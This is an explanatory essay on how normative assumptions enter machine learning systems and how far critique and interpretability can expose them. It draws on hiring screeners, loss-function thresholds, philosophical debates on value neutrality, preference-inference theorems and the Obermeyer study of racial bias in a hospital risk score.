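# Can critique expose the normative assumptions in machine learning systems?

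## What are normative assumptions, and what would it mean to expose them?

Machine learning builds software from examples rather than from rules written out by engineers. Engineers give a program a large set of cases and a numerical goal, and the program adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit the cases well. The resulting learned systems now rank job applicants, sort patients by medical need, filter email and write text.

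A normative assumption is a judgement about what is good, fair, normal or important that underlies how a system works. Sales records could refute the factual assumption that people who sold well in their last job will sell well in this one, but they could not refute the normative assumption that the best employee is the one who sells the most. Philosophers, media scholars, social scientists and journalists have tried to expose such judgements in machine learning, and much of this work is called critique. Researchers who study the computations inside models have a related aim but use very different tools. How much either group can expose depends on how the judgements entered the system, so it helps to follow one system as it is built.

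### From a vacancy to a ranked list

Suppose a retailer receives two thousand applications for forty sales jobs and wants a model to rank them. The retailer has already made a value judgement before anyone touches the data, by deciding that its problem is picking the wrong people. Poor sales might equally come from low pay or bad scheduling, which a ranking model cannot fix. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019), a paper on how organisations turn their goals into predictions, observes that most ethical assessments skip this step and examine only the finished model.

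The next choice is the target variable, the quantity that the model learns to predict. "Good employee" is not a quantity, so the retailer could use predicted sales instead, which would turn hiring into a sales-forecasting problem. Other substitutes would favour other people. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) gives the example of police recruitment. Some officers are good at making arrests and others at building rapport with the community, so who gets hired depends on which outcome the builders specify, or how they weight several outcomes. More data would not remove the choice. According to *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2019), a review of companies that sell hiring software, it is impossible even to define an objective measure of a good employee. *FairTargetSim* (2024) is an interactive demonstration in which users define two target variables on real psychometric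 test data and see how the definitions affect fairness.

The data and labels bring in further judgements, some of them by accident. Many firms keep poor records of how their staff perform, as *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* notes, so a developer may have to use whatever exists, such as clock-in times. Kindness to customers usually isn't recorded. A retailer that labels past employees "good" if they were rarely late treats punctuality as a mark of merit, perhaps only because the data was available. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) explains that if people with an immigrant background are on average poorer and live further from work, this label puts them at a disadvantage even where they outperform their colleagues in other respects.

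Then the engineers pick a loss function, the formula that scores the model's mistakes during training. Let *p* be the probability that an applicant is suitable, *a* the loss from rejecting a suitable person and *b* the loss from interviewing an unsuitable one. The average loss is *pa* for a rejection and (1 − *p*)*b* for an interview, so an interview has the lower average loss whenever *p* is greater than *b*/(*a* + *b*). If the two losses are equal, the cut-off is 0.5. If missing a suitable person counts four times as heavily, it drops to 0.2. An applicant with a probability of 0.3 would get an interview under the second weighting and a rejection under the first, on the same evidence. The weighting also depends on whose losses are counted, since the retailer's wasted hour and the applicant's lost income are both real. The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson uses the loss function as an example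 in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* because it should approximate the real loss from a wrong prediction, which can be measured along many dimensions.

A retailer in 2026 may skip most of this and ask a general-purpose language model to read the applications. The screening then depends partly on post-training, the later stage in which developers shape how the model answers, for example by having people rate its replies or by writing principles for it to follow. Raters who reward confident verdicts would produce a different screener from raters who reward hedged ones, even if neither group had thought about hiring.

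The last stage is deployment, where the same ranking can advise a recruiter or reject people without human review. In *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, Hale (2026) reported on a lawsuit against Workday, a company that sells hiring software. The plaintiff says the company's screening tool blocked him from more than 100 jobs before any employer considered him. It is also unsettled who is responsible for such an outcome. The radio station Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, described a case against the company as a test of whether responsibility for alleged discrimination extends to the vendor, with a class-action hearing due in March 2027.

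### Three things called "encoded values"

A critic who finds that the retailer's model disadvantages people with long commutes might say that the model encodes a value. This could be a claim about intentions, that the designers wanted punctual staff and built the system to find them. It could be a claim about what the model learned, such as a link between certain postcodes and lateness that nobody asked for and perhaps nobody noticed. Or it could be a claim about the effects of using the model, that people from outlying districts get fewer interviews. Each claim needs its own evidence, because design documents can establish an intention that the trained model fails to carry out, and a skewed outcome can arise without anyone intending it.

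In *Values in Machine Learning*, the philosopher of science Tom Sterkenburg clarifies part of this with a taxonomy from the philosopher Zina Ward. Values can cause a choice, and a choice can affect things that people value. Every machine learning system is trivially value-laden in these causal senses, because somebody wanted it built and it has consequences. The more informative claims concern reasons, either those that actually moved someone or those that would justify the choice. The retailer's engineer may have used lateness because the data were free, and may defend it as a measure of diligence. Sterkenburg treats talk of a value-laden algorithm as talk about engineers' choices. That account fits the target variable well, but it fits a postcode pattern less well, because no engineer chose the pattern. This is why the definition above places normative assumptions in a system's workings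 as well as in its makers' minds.

### Are the values only in the use?

An older view holds that all of this looks for values in the wrong place. In *"Guns Don't Kill, People Kill"; Values in and/or Around Technologies*, the philosopher Joseph Pitt (2014) defends the neutrality thesis, which holds that only people and their uses of technological artefacts contain values, not the artefacts themselves. His best-known target is the story that the planner Robert Moses had bridges over the Long Island parkways in New York built low to keep out buses, and with them the Black residents who relied on public transport to reach the beaches. Historians dispute this story. Pitt asks his opponents to point to the value in a drawing of such a bridge, and argues that they can point only to a number for its height.

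Boaz Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, reconstructs the argument that technology is value-neutral from two premises: values are embedded in an artefact, in any interesting sense, only if people can identify them empirically from the artefact, and people cannot do so. Miller rejects both. Values may be effective precisely because people don't notice them, as with city benches whose armrests stop homeless people from lying down. And observers often can identify values, since some design documents state them outright. Under Miller's own test, an artefact embodies a value if its function is value-laden, that function requires certain physical features, and those features have no other reasonable justification.

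The test works well for the bench, but its last condition is hard to meet for the retailer's model, because almost any feature the model uses can also be justified by saying that it improves the predictions. Miller's definition of a value is easier to apply here. It counts as a value anything that serves as a basis for telling states of affairs apart and ranking some above others. A model that ranks applicants by expected punctuality supplies such a basis, whatever its users feel about punctuality. Pitt is right that the retailer could ignore the ranking or reverse it. But anyone who uses it as intended adopts its ordering of people, and that is enough to give critics something to find.

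### Does learning from data need values, or only assumptions?

Machine learning can't just follow the data, because data never settle a general conclusion by themselves. The sequence 2, 4, 8 continues with 16 if each number doubles the one before, but with 14 if the steps grow by two each time. Both rules fit everything observed so far, so anyone who predicts the next number must prefer one on other grounds. A defender of neutrality who accepts that people choose the goal might still claim that the learning itself just follows the data. *The Immortal Science of ML* (Mel Andrews, 2025) calls a belief of this sort the theory-free ideal, the notion that science should strip out prior theory and that machine learning finally makes this possible.

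The no-free-lunch theorems in learning theory support the same conclusion. They show that if all possible environments are equally likely, no learning algorithm generalises better than any other across all of them, so a method does well only where its built-in assumptions suit the problem. Andrews places these assumptions in problem formulation, data collection, and model design, training and evaluation. Andrews cites AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, as an example of theory put to good use. Its inputs include evolutionary relationships between proteins and templates from similar known structures.

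Relying on theory is not the same as relying on values, though, and Andrews stays agnostic about the parallel value-free ideal, which holds that only epistemic considerations such as accuracy and simplicity should guide an inference. Johnson goes further. She grants that data carry social patterns and that real engineers face commercial pressure, and she argues along two lines that even a superhuman engineer, indifferent to profit, could not build a value-free algorithm for real-world decisions.

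One argument is that nobody can cleanly separate epistemic standards from social ones. The US drug regulator approved the sleeping pill Ambien in 1992 with one recommended dose for everybody, after trials that had ignored average metabolic differences between men and women. About twenty years later, researchers found that doctors were prescribing women nearly twice the dose they should have had, which left many unfit to drive the next morning. Treating all patients alike was the simpler hypothesis. Johnson argues that, in a setting where the male body already counted as the standard case, preferring the simpler hypothesis also meant adopting that social ranking. The other argument is that how accurate a system needs to be depends on how bad its mistakes would be, which is an ethical matter. An image recogniser that is right 75 per cent of the time is accurate enough to switch on office lights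 but not to stop a car before it hits a pedestrian.

Sterkenburg thinks that "learning needs values" follows too quickly from "learning needs assumptions". Someone who infers from one sample that all samples of a salt share a crystal form relies on a principle about crystals, and believes it because it seems true. The assumption has an epistemic motive, so the inference doesn't need a social value to support it. Yet he accepts that in practice other judgements always come in, which narrows the disagreement. Even an early network for reading handwritten digits learned from postcodes on letters that passed through the post office in Buffalo, New York, so someone had to judge that Buffalo's mail was representative enough. Some of the non-epistemic considerations Sterkenburg lists, such as mathematical convenience, are far from judgements about what is fair or important, so "value-laden" in this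 literature covers more than "resting on a normative assumption".

One remaining defence of neutrality is that the model only reports probabilities, while people make every decision and the ethical judgements it involves. The maker of COMPAS, a program that US judges use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, describes it in roughly these terms, saying that the tool assists with assessment while practitioners plan and act. Johnson replies that risk scores do sway judges' rulings. She allows that assigning probabilities might in itself be value-free, but says such programs would be nearly useless if the probabilities didn't influence decisions. The same applies to the retailer, who commissioned a ranking in order to use it.

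### What critique is

In philosophy, a critique is an inquiry into the assumptions and conditions that make a practice or a body of knowledge seem natural. Unlike a critique in the everyday sense of a list of complaints, it can end in approval. Critics from different traditions share the word but look for different things.

In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Immanuel Kant asked what must already be in place for experience and knowledge to be possible. Applied to the retailer's model, his question becomes what must be in place before it can predict who will be a "good employee". Somebody must have kept records, treated very different workers as comparable, and assumed that performance can be quantified.

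Ideology critique, which descends from Karl Marx, studies how ideas make an arrangement look natural or good for everyone when it serves only some people. For example, *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* reports that some vendors of hiring software look for candidates who "fit" an existing team. An ideology critic would ask whether the word makes the current composition of the staff look like a quality of the applicant.

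Michel Foucault's genealogy traces how a category that now looks self-evident came about through particular institutions and struggles, and so could have been otherwise. In *Surface Reading LLMs* (2025), the media theorist Hannes Bajohr includes in this tradition scholars who trace machine learning back to Cartesian rationalism, the nineteenth-century urge to quantify human experience, and cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century science of control and feedback. The method has a known weakness, and Bajohr quotes the historian David Bates, who complains that critics always know in advance that the history will turn up money, institutional backing, and exclusions.

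Immanent critique judges a practice by its own professed standards, which are hard for the people being criticised to reject. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of language models as résumé screeners, comes close to this in its design. Its starting norm is that a résumé with every qualification the job description requires should at least reach the shortlist, so the standard comes largely from the employer's own advertisement. The researchers took 14 job descriptions from the Indian labour market, built 210 résumés by adding or removing one or more qualifications (removing SQL from a software engineer's résumé, for instance), and ran each résumé 20 times through each of four models, for 16,800 evaluations in all. Such a test can catch a screener that departs from the advertisement, but it cannot show whether the advertised requirements are the right ones.

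The phrase "hermeneutics of suspicion" is associated with the French philosopher Paul Ricoeur, who grouped Marx, Nietzsche and Freud as readers who treat the surface meaning of a text as a disguise. If a language model writes a courteous, even-handed rejection letter, a suspicious reader might see in it the employer's wish to avoid a lawsuit. That reading may be right, but a curt letter could have supported an equally damning one. Bajohr finds this preference for hidden meaning over surface meaning throughout critical research on machine learning.

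He also sorts that research by the kind of question it addresses. Work on the *epistemology* of machine learning concerns whether these systems can understand, reason or bear responsibility. Work on its *epistēmē*, Foucault's term for the unspoken ground rules of a period's knowledge, uncovers the historical and cultural assumptions behind their design. Work on its *epistemics* examines particular systems, including their datasets, training methods, labour and money. Bajohr calls these ideal types, and they overlap. Whether the retailer's model understands what a salesperson does is a question of epistemology, though the commuters lose their interviews whatever the answer. An inquiry into where the idea of scoring workers came from belongs to the epistēmē, and an inquiry into why this company used clock-in times belongs to epistemics.

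Much of this scholarship is called critical AI. *Critical AI* (Raley and Rhee, 2023) describes a field that combines explanation with critique and requires technical as well as historical and social literacy. It also invites literary scholars to work on interpretability, on the grounds that the problem should suit people who study interpretation. Engineers use the word more narrowly. Technical interpretability is research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal computations. A researcher might record the numbers a network computes while processing an application, look for a pattern in them that tracks the applicant's postcode, and alter that pattern to see whether the ranking changes.

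### Four things "expose" can mean

Someone who claims to have exposed an assumption in the retailer's model may have done any of four things. The least demanding is to show that the assumption exists, for example by submitting the same application with a nearby address and with a distant one. If the ranks differ consistently, distance affects the ranking.

Locating the assumption requires more evidence. The penalty might come from using lateness as the label, from old records in which managers marked commuters down, or from a language model's general training, and each source needs a different fix. Testing outputs alone often cannot rule out any of the three. Company documents may identify the source if the company recorded its reasons and lets outsiders read them.

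Explaining how the assumption works means showing which information about the applicant the model uses, how that information changes the score, and what would happen without it. A critic can learn from a memo that the retailer rewarded punctuality without knowing whether the model predicts punctuality from addresses, job histories or something nobody has thought of.

Showing that an assumption is wrong requires a standard to judge it by, as well as evidence that the system makes it. *Demarcating value demarcation in ML* starts from the view that all machine learning is value-laden, so the problem is to tell legitimate influences from illegitimate ones. It proposes judging a system by whether it is adequate for a particular purpose and setting. One of its examples is an academic recruitment tool that scores the sentiment of résumés. The tool rates a sentence about being "a highly motivated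 individual" as positive and a plain statement of interest in a software role as neutral. Those two scores are enough to show that it rewards a certain style of self-praise. To call this a mistake, a critic also has to argue that enthusiastic phrasing is a poor guide to who will do the job well, or that rewarding it is unfair to applicants whose culture discourages boasting. The retailer's preference for punctual staff also has to be judged against the job, and it might be unjustified for a sales assistant with flexible hours but reasonable for a train driver.

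## Why can they not simply be read off a learned system?

If the retailer gave a critic a file containing its trained hiring model, the critic would have everything that determines how the model scores an applicant, but probably still couldn't point to the part that favours punctual people. In *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell gives three reasons why such systems are opaque. Their owners keep them secret, most people lack the training to read them, and the scale and form of the computation don't suit human reasoning.

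### Secrecy, skill and scale

Companies have commercial reasons for secrecy, and sometimes security reasons, since a spammer who knew exactly how an email filter worked could write messages that get past it. But outsiders can sometimes get around secrecy with little effort. Offert and Phan (2024), in *A sign that spells*, describe a case from July 2022, when OpenAI announced a new technique that would make its image generator, DALL·E 2, show a more diverse range of people. The company didn't say what the technique was, so users could easily have assumed that the model itself had been improved. On the same day, Andy Baio, a Twitter user, posted the results of the unfinished prompt "a sign that spells". The generator had returned pictures of people holding signs with words such as "woman", "black" and "Asian". Baio concluded that OpenAI was simply adding words to some users' prompts.

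A recruiter who lacks the training to read code can hire someone who has it, and schools can train more people. But even an expert with full access to the retailer's file would struggle with the scale and form of the computation. One of Burrell's examples is a network that recognises handwritten digits. A person explaining how to tell a 7 from a 1 would mention the horizontal bar at the top. The network doesn't divide the task into steps like that, so an expert who follows all its arithmetic won't find a step that means "look for the bar".

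### No rule to quote

If the retailer's engineers had written the ranking program by hand, it might contain a line that subtracts ten points from anyone who lives more than an hour away. A critic could quote the line, find out who wrote it and ask why. A learned system contains the numbers that training produced, and a penalty for distance can arise from several of them at once.

Suppose a simple model gives applicants four points for owning a car, half a point for each year with their last employer, and two points for having worked in the same town before. Compared with applicants who live near the shops, those from outlying districts are 30 percentage points less likely to own a car, have spent an average of two fewer years with their last employer, and are 40 percentage points less likely to have worked in the town. The average gap between the two groups is 4 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 2 + 2 × 0.4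 = 3 points. None of the model's numbers represents distance, and a critic couldn't calculate the penalty for living in an outlying district from the model's file alone, because it depends on how the two groups differ. Deleting car ownership would remove 1.2 of the 3 points, but if the engineers then retrained the model, some of the lost weight might move to the other two features.

That model has three parameters, whereas a large language model has billions, arranged in layers so that the effect of each depends on many others. In one common type of network, an engineer can double all the numbers that feed an internal unit and halve all the numbers that carry its result onwards without changing any output. An engineer can therefore learn very little from the size of a single parameter alone.

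Bajohr illustrates the older kind of program with *I AM THAT I AM*, a poem by Brion Gysin and Ian Sommerville that runs through the orderings of the words in its title. Anyone who knows the rule can write out the whole poem. Bajohr argues that nobody can reconstruct a statistical text generator this way, because probability distributions shape its behaviour and its possible outputs have no practical limit. Randomness is only part of the difficulty. A developer can remove the chance variation between runs by making a language model always choose its most likely next word, but the model's parameters still won't form a rule that a person could state and dispute.

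### Spaces that nobody can picture

Before a network compares images or applicants, it converts each one into a list of numbers, which engineers treat as a position in a many-dimensional feature space. Offert and Phan use the example of CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021 after training it on about 400 million image-text pairs. The best-known version represents every image as 512 numbers. It places texts in the same space, so software can estimate how well a caption fits a picture by comparing their positions.

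CLIP represents a picture as 512 numbers, which has been called semantic compression. An ordinary program compressing a photograph of a tomato would give the most common colour, red, the shortest code, and anyone with the code table could translate it back. CLIP's numbers have meaning only through their closeness to the numbers for other pictures of tomatoes. A critic who suspects that CLIP treats white people as the default kind of person would therefore need to examine which pictures and words the model places near each other across the whole space, because the coordinates of any one picture wouldn't show it.

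Distances in such a space also behave in unfamiliar ways. Offert and Phan quote a 1999 result by Beyer and colleagues that, under certain broad conditions, the distance from a point to its nearest neighbour approaches the distance to its farthest as the number of dimensions grows. Two points picked at random in a square with sides of length 1 are about 0.52 apart on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much the distance typically varies) of about 0.25, nearly half the average. In the 512-dimensional version of the square, each dimension contributes 1/6 on average to the squared distance, so the typical distance is about √(512/6), or 9.2. The standard deviation is still only about 0.24, less than 3 per cent of the average, so nearly all the points are about equally far from one another.

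Offert and Phan seem to go too far when they conclude that distances between data points tend to become illegible, and blame this for online shops that recommend a second drill press to someone who has just bought one. The calculation behind this conclusion assumes that the coordinates vary independently, but training arranges the points into patterns. CLIP would be useless for finding pictures of tomatoes if its distances carried no information. Software can use these distances even though people have trouble interpreting them. The shop has apparently measured similarity rather well, and the mistake was its designers' choice to treat similarity as a sign of what people will buy next.

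Researchers often respond by using methods such as t-SNE, UMAP or principal component analysis to map hundreds of dimensions onto two. Offert and Phan warn that every such map loses information, and some of the loss follows from geometry. In two dimensions, at most three points can all be the same distance from one another, whereas in 512 dimensions up to 513 can. If a model places four occupations at equal distances from one another, any two-dimensional map must show some pairs closer together than others, which a critic could easily mistake for a prejudice in the model.

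Examining the training data doesn't avoid the problem either, at least for the largest datasets. Nobody can look through all of LAION, a family of huge captioned-image datasets, so critics search it with a retrieval tool. Offert and Phan point out that this tool runs on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and that the most significant general critique of a LAION dataset used the tool to find misogynistic and pornographic material. That finding is valid because the images are in the dataset. But what the critics could find depended on how CLIP matches pictures with words, so they could have missed images it matches badly.

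Bajohr distinguishes this from the more familiar complaint that nobody can explain how a network gets from its input to its output. Engineers can write down every operation in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, including the 96 attention heads that run in parallel in each layer, but nobody can picture what happens. He calls this an "intuition gap" and connects it with the philosopher Edmund Husserl, who worried that formal procedures lose contact with the experience that first gave them meaning. Scientists have this gap too, and Bajohr reads saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that most affected the output, as one way they give themselves something to look at.

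He also holds that much of what these models do is inaccessible to human cognition in principle. People may be unable to picture it, but they can establish things they can't picture. An accountant can find a fraud among a million transactions without holding them all in mind. The more serious problem for critics is that they can no longer recognise a judgement on sight. Someone who reads "young and energetic" in a job advertisement knows at once whom it will discourage, but can't spot a judgement that way in a list of 512 numbers.

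### The same decisions from opposite values

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that an agent's preferences can't be inferred from its behaviour alone. They were studying whether an AI system could learn what humans want by watching them, given that humans often act against their own interests. The same limit applies when critics try to infer a system's values from what it does, without examining its internals, much as economists infer shoppers' preferences from their purchases.

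They describe a person by two functions. The reward function *R* represents what the person values, and gives every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1. The planner *p* represents how well or badly the person pursues those values, and turns the reward function into a policy π, a complete list of what the person does in each situation. The observer knows the policy and looks for a planner and reward function that would produce it, so that *p*(*R*) = π. The theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof takes one line, because one planner ignores the reward function and always outputs that policy.

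Suppose a loan officer approves everyone with a steady income and refuses everyone without one. Let *R* be 1 for approving an applicant with a steady income or refusing one without, and −1 for the opposite decisions. At least three explanations fit:

| What the officer values | How the officer chooses | Steady income | No steady income |
|---|---|---|---|
| *R* (sound loans) | Takes the action with the highest reward | Approve | Refuse |
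| −*R* (unsound loans) | Takes the action with the lowest reward | Approve | Refuse |
| Nothing (every reward is 0) | Follows a fixed list and ignores reward | Approve | Refuse |

The officer in the middle row wants to make bad loans but always chooses the opposite of what would achieve that, and so makes only good decisions. Watching for longer wouldn't help, because all three explanations imply the same decision for every possible applicant. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy. They contrast this problem with two milder kinds of ambiguity. Doubling every reward doesn't change which actions are best, so that ambiguity is harmless. An observer can resolve others by watching a fully rational agent in enough different environments, but that method no longer works once the agent may be irrational.

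An observer can't rule out the middle row by preferring the simplest explanation, even though the row seems absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity as Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Adding two minus signs to the program for the top row, one for the values and one for the planner, gives a program for the middle row. The two programs are almost the same length, so comparing their simplicity doesn't show whether the officer likes sound loans or hates them.

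The explanation that gives the officer no values also does well on this measure. In the shortest program for a planner and reward function that fit the behaviour, running the planner on the reward function produces the officer's policy. A few more lines turn that policy into a planner that only repeats it, so the explanation without values is never much longer than the shortest one. These results depend on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent a language in which a chosen explanation is one character long.

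Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation most people would accept is longer than the empty one, because it has to describe human biases in detail, such as how far an irrelevant number shifts the price someone will pay for chocolate. They offer this as a conjecture, and it is the weakest part of the case, because an accurate account of human biases could be very long and still be the shortest way to reproduce human behaviour, which is complicated too. Even if the conjecture fails, the two minus signs still prevent simplicity from picking out the right values.

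People do infer one another's motives, and they often agree. From this, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share some beliefs about which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that nobody could have learned these beliefs from observation alone. They call these beliefs normative assumptions. In their usage the assumptions belong to the observer, whereas elsewhere in this discussion the term refers to judgements in the system under study. A critic who infers a system's values from its behaviour also has to make some assumptions of the observer's kind.

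The mathematics does not require the officer to be human, so it could also apply to a lending model. But the theorem assumes the observer has only the policy, and the bank has more than that. It knows which loss function it trained the model to minimise, and it can inspect or alter the model's internal computations, which *Learning human preferences* calls white-box access. It is also unclear whether a lending model has a reward function at all. If the model estimates the chance of default and compares the result with a cut-off, there may be no answer to whether it "really" likes sound loans.

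If a model ranks applicants from a poor district below equally sound applicants from elsewhere, critics can establish this from its behaviour, but they can't tell from that behaviour alone why it does so. The model might be optimizing for profit with a bad estimate of risk in that district, or it might have learned to avoid the district while estimating risk well.

The reason for a system's choices matters for predicting what it will do somewhere new. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and has learned exactly how well each works. In the patients observed so far, treatment A works for 40 per cent and treatment B for 60 per cent. The doctors then consider using the system for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. On one model of the disease that fits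 all the records, A would work for 20 per cent of these patients and B for 80 per cent. On another that fits equally well, A would work for 80 per cent and B for 40 per cent. An observer can't tell which model the system uses, so they can't tell which treatment it would choose.

Bellot and colleagues prove a related result about fairness. They consider a system that tries to raise some measure of benefit between 0 and 1, and the benefit it expects a person would have got from the same decision as a member of another group. The gap, which is this expected benefit minus the actual one, is 0 if the system "intends" to be fair. If the observed average benefit is 0.7, behaviour shows only that the gap lies between −0.7 and 0.3, because the expected benefit could be anything from 0 to 1. The range always includes 0, so behaviour can never prove that the system intends to be unfair. It is also always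 one unit wide, so behaviour can never show that the system is close to fair.

This limit applies only to the system's beliefs about what would happen to people if they belonged to another group. An auditor can still learn about the decision itself, for example by changing the address on an application and seeing its ranking fall. Bellot and colleagues also show that a system's behaviour can be used to bound how much harm it believes its decisions cause, provided that it predicts their effects correctly. If 60 per cent of borrowers would stay solvent without a loan and 40 per cent would stay solvent with one, then lending to all of them must push at least 20 per cent into insolvency. Evidence from several environments, or knowledge of what causes what, can narrow the range of explanations further.

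Developers often train language models with a learned reward function, which scores replies based on human ratings. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) describes this function as opaque itself. Some researchers try to reconstruct it from the trained model's behaviour. *Learning from Failures* (2025) acknowledges that infinitely many reward functions could explain the same behaviour, and tries to narrow them down by including failures in the reconstruction, whereas earlier methods treated all pairs of preferred and rejected replies alike. A critic who studies a chatbot also has to allow for answers that vary from run to run, and for training that may have taught the model not to express some attitudes.

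### Does data mining remove the ground for critique?

Better access or better methods might help with all these obstacles. The legal philosopher Rouvroy (2013), in *The end(s) of critique*, doubts that critique is still possible at all. She criticises what she calls data behaviourism, which means producing knowledge about what people will do from correlations in large datasets, without asking about their motives or listening to what they say. Following Foucault, she takes critique to mean challenging the categories through which people perceive and evaluate the world, rather than judging particular cases by those categories.

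Her first reason draws on the sociologist Luc Boltanski, who distinguishes reality from the world. Reality is the settled picture that institutions construct, with its job titles, risk classes and diagnoses, while the world is whatever happens, including what the picture leaves out. Critique depends on the gap between them, because events that don't fit the categories give people grounds to question them. Rouvroy argues that profiling closes this gap. Profiles seem to emerge from the data as if nobody had constructed them, and institutions then act on them. A bank that classes someone as a bad risk and refuses the loan never finds out whether that person would have repaid, so it gets no evidence that could contradict the profile.

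She also argues that profiling makes testing obsolete. Laboratories and courts test a claim at a particular time and at some distance from the people who made it. A profiling system updates itself continuously, and every outcome becomes more data for it, whether or not its prediction came true. Rouvroy concedes that people check these systems, but says they check only whether the systems work as intended. She thinks the problem is worse in security settings, because a successful system prevents the events it predicts, so nobody can tell what share of its alarms were false.

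The last reason concerns the people such a system affects. A law is addressed to someone who can understand it, choose to break it and explain that choice to a judge. Rouvroy argues that people become subjects partly through giving such accounts of themselves. Profiling instead works with fragments of a person's behaviour and statistical patterns across many people, and it acts by sending alerts or rearranging people's surroundings. Drivers can break a speed limit and argue about it afterwards, but if their car cannot exceed the limit, they have no such occasion to argue. Rouvroy therefore expects little from transparency tools, because people who could see everything would still have no time or place to contest it.

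Rouvroy's description of the feedback loop is accurate for many systems, but a bank could break the loop by lending to a random sample of the applicants its model would refuse and counting how many repay. Prediction also starts with a question, although she suggests that data mining does not. In the hiring example, somebody first decided to predict sales or lateness, and Rouvroy grants in a note that people design, train and supervise these systems. Much of her first argument is about how profiles *appear*, "to the general public at least". Presenting a constructed category as a discovery is a very old way of protecting it, and critics have long experience with that.

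The claim that testing has become obsolete is also too strong. In the résumé audit described earlier, outsiders judged language models against employers' own advertisements, which goes beyond checking whether software runs as intended. Rouvroy's point holds better for the many systems that outsiders cannot access, although the obstacle there is the secrecy Burrell described, which a court or regulator could lift.

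Language models raise a difficulty for her third reason. Rouvroy was writing around 2012 about fraud detection, smart video surveillance and personalised recommendations, which mostly affected people without communicating with them in words. Much of her hope for critique rested on language, because courts, theatres and literature all make people speak and answer one another. Systems that write are now part of everyday communication, and Bajohr stresses that people encounter them first of all as text. An applicant turned down by a chatbot can ask why, get a reply in full sentences and object to it. A critic knows how to read that reply, unlike a list of 512 numbers.

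But an exchange of words can fall short of the hearing Rouvroy had in mind. The applicant's objection may have no effect on the decision, and the reasons in the reply may have nothing to do with the computation that produced the score. Many applicants won't even have that exchange. If the retailer runs a language model over two thousand applications and forwards the top hundred to a manager, the other nineteen hundred applicants never exchange a word with the model, and Rouvroy's account of a system that affects people without addressing them fits their case as well as it did in 2012.

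## What have critics found in prediction targets, training data and research papers?

Critics who can't find a judgement in a model's parameters can still study what people chose and wrote while building it. People picked the target variable and sorted the training data, and researchers published papers explaining why their methods were worthwhile. Critics have found normative assumptions in all three, and one of the clearest cases comes from American hospitals.

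### Sick patients with low bills

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use software to choose the patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a widely used commercial product that gave each patient a risk score. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for its programme and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

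The researchers obtained scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015 and linked them to diagnoses, laboratory results and insurance claims. If the score measured need, Black and White patients with the same score should have been about equally ill. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3 per cent more than the White patients' average of 3.8. At any given score, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

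The software did not use race as an input. Its target variable was the patient's total medical costs in the following year, which it predicted about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues list other reasons why sick people may get less care, including transport, the demands of work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and the way doctors treat them. An accurate prediction of spending therefore understates the needs of people who get too little care.

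To see how much depended on the target, the researchers trained three new models in the same way and changed only what each one predicted. They then looked at the patients whom each model placed in the top 3 per cent:

| Target variable | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
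| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A developer could have defended any of these targets as a reasonable way to find patients who would benefit, yet the share of Black patients nearly doubled between the first row and the last. The larger rise reported in the study's abstract, from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent, comes from a simulation rather than a change of target. The researchers kept replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill.

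Doctors had the final say over many enrolments, but they corrected very little of this. The patients who joined the programme were 19.2 per cent Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3 per cent, and picking those with the worst predicted health within each score band would have produced 26.9 per cent. This is some evidence against relying on human judgement to supply the values that a score leaves out.

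When Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

The study exposed the assumption in every sense distinguished earlier. It showed that the software treated spending as need, located this in the target variable, and explained how it lowered Black patients' scores. It also judged the assumption by the software's stated purpose of finding people with complex health needs, which makes the study a good example of immanent critique. The study depended on the researchers' unusual access to the inputs, the scores, the objective and the patients' later health. Critics with only the outputs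 could have found the gap in illness, with some luck, but would have had to guess its source.

The new targets also contain judgements. Counting chronic conditions gives mild arthritis the same weight as advanced heart failure. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that no single measure captures health, and they call the choice of cost as a target reasonable in some respects, since the programme was partly meant to save money. Their evidence is strong against a hospital that says it wants to help the sickest patients, but a critic would need a different argument against one that openly wanted to reduce its bills.

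### When more information makes the prediction worse

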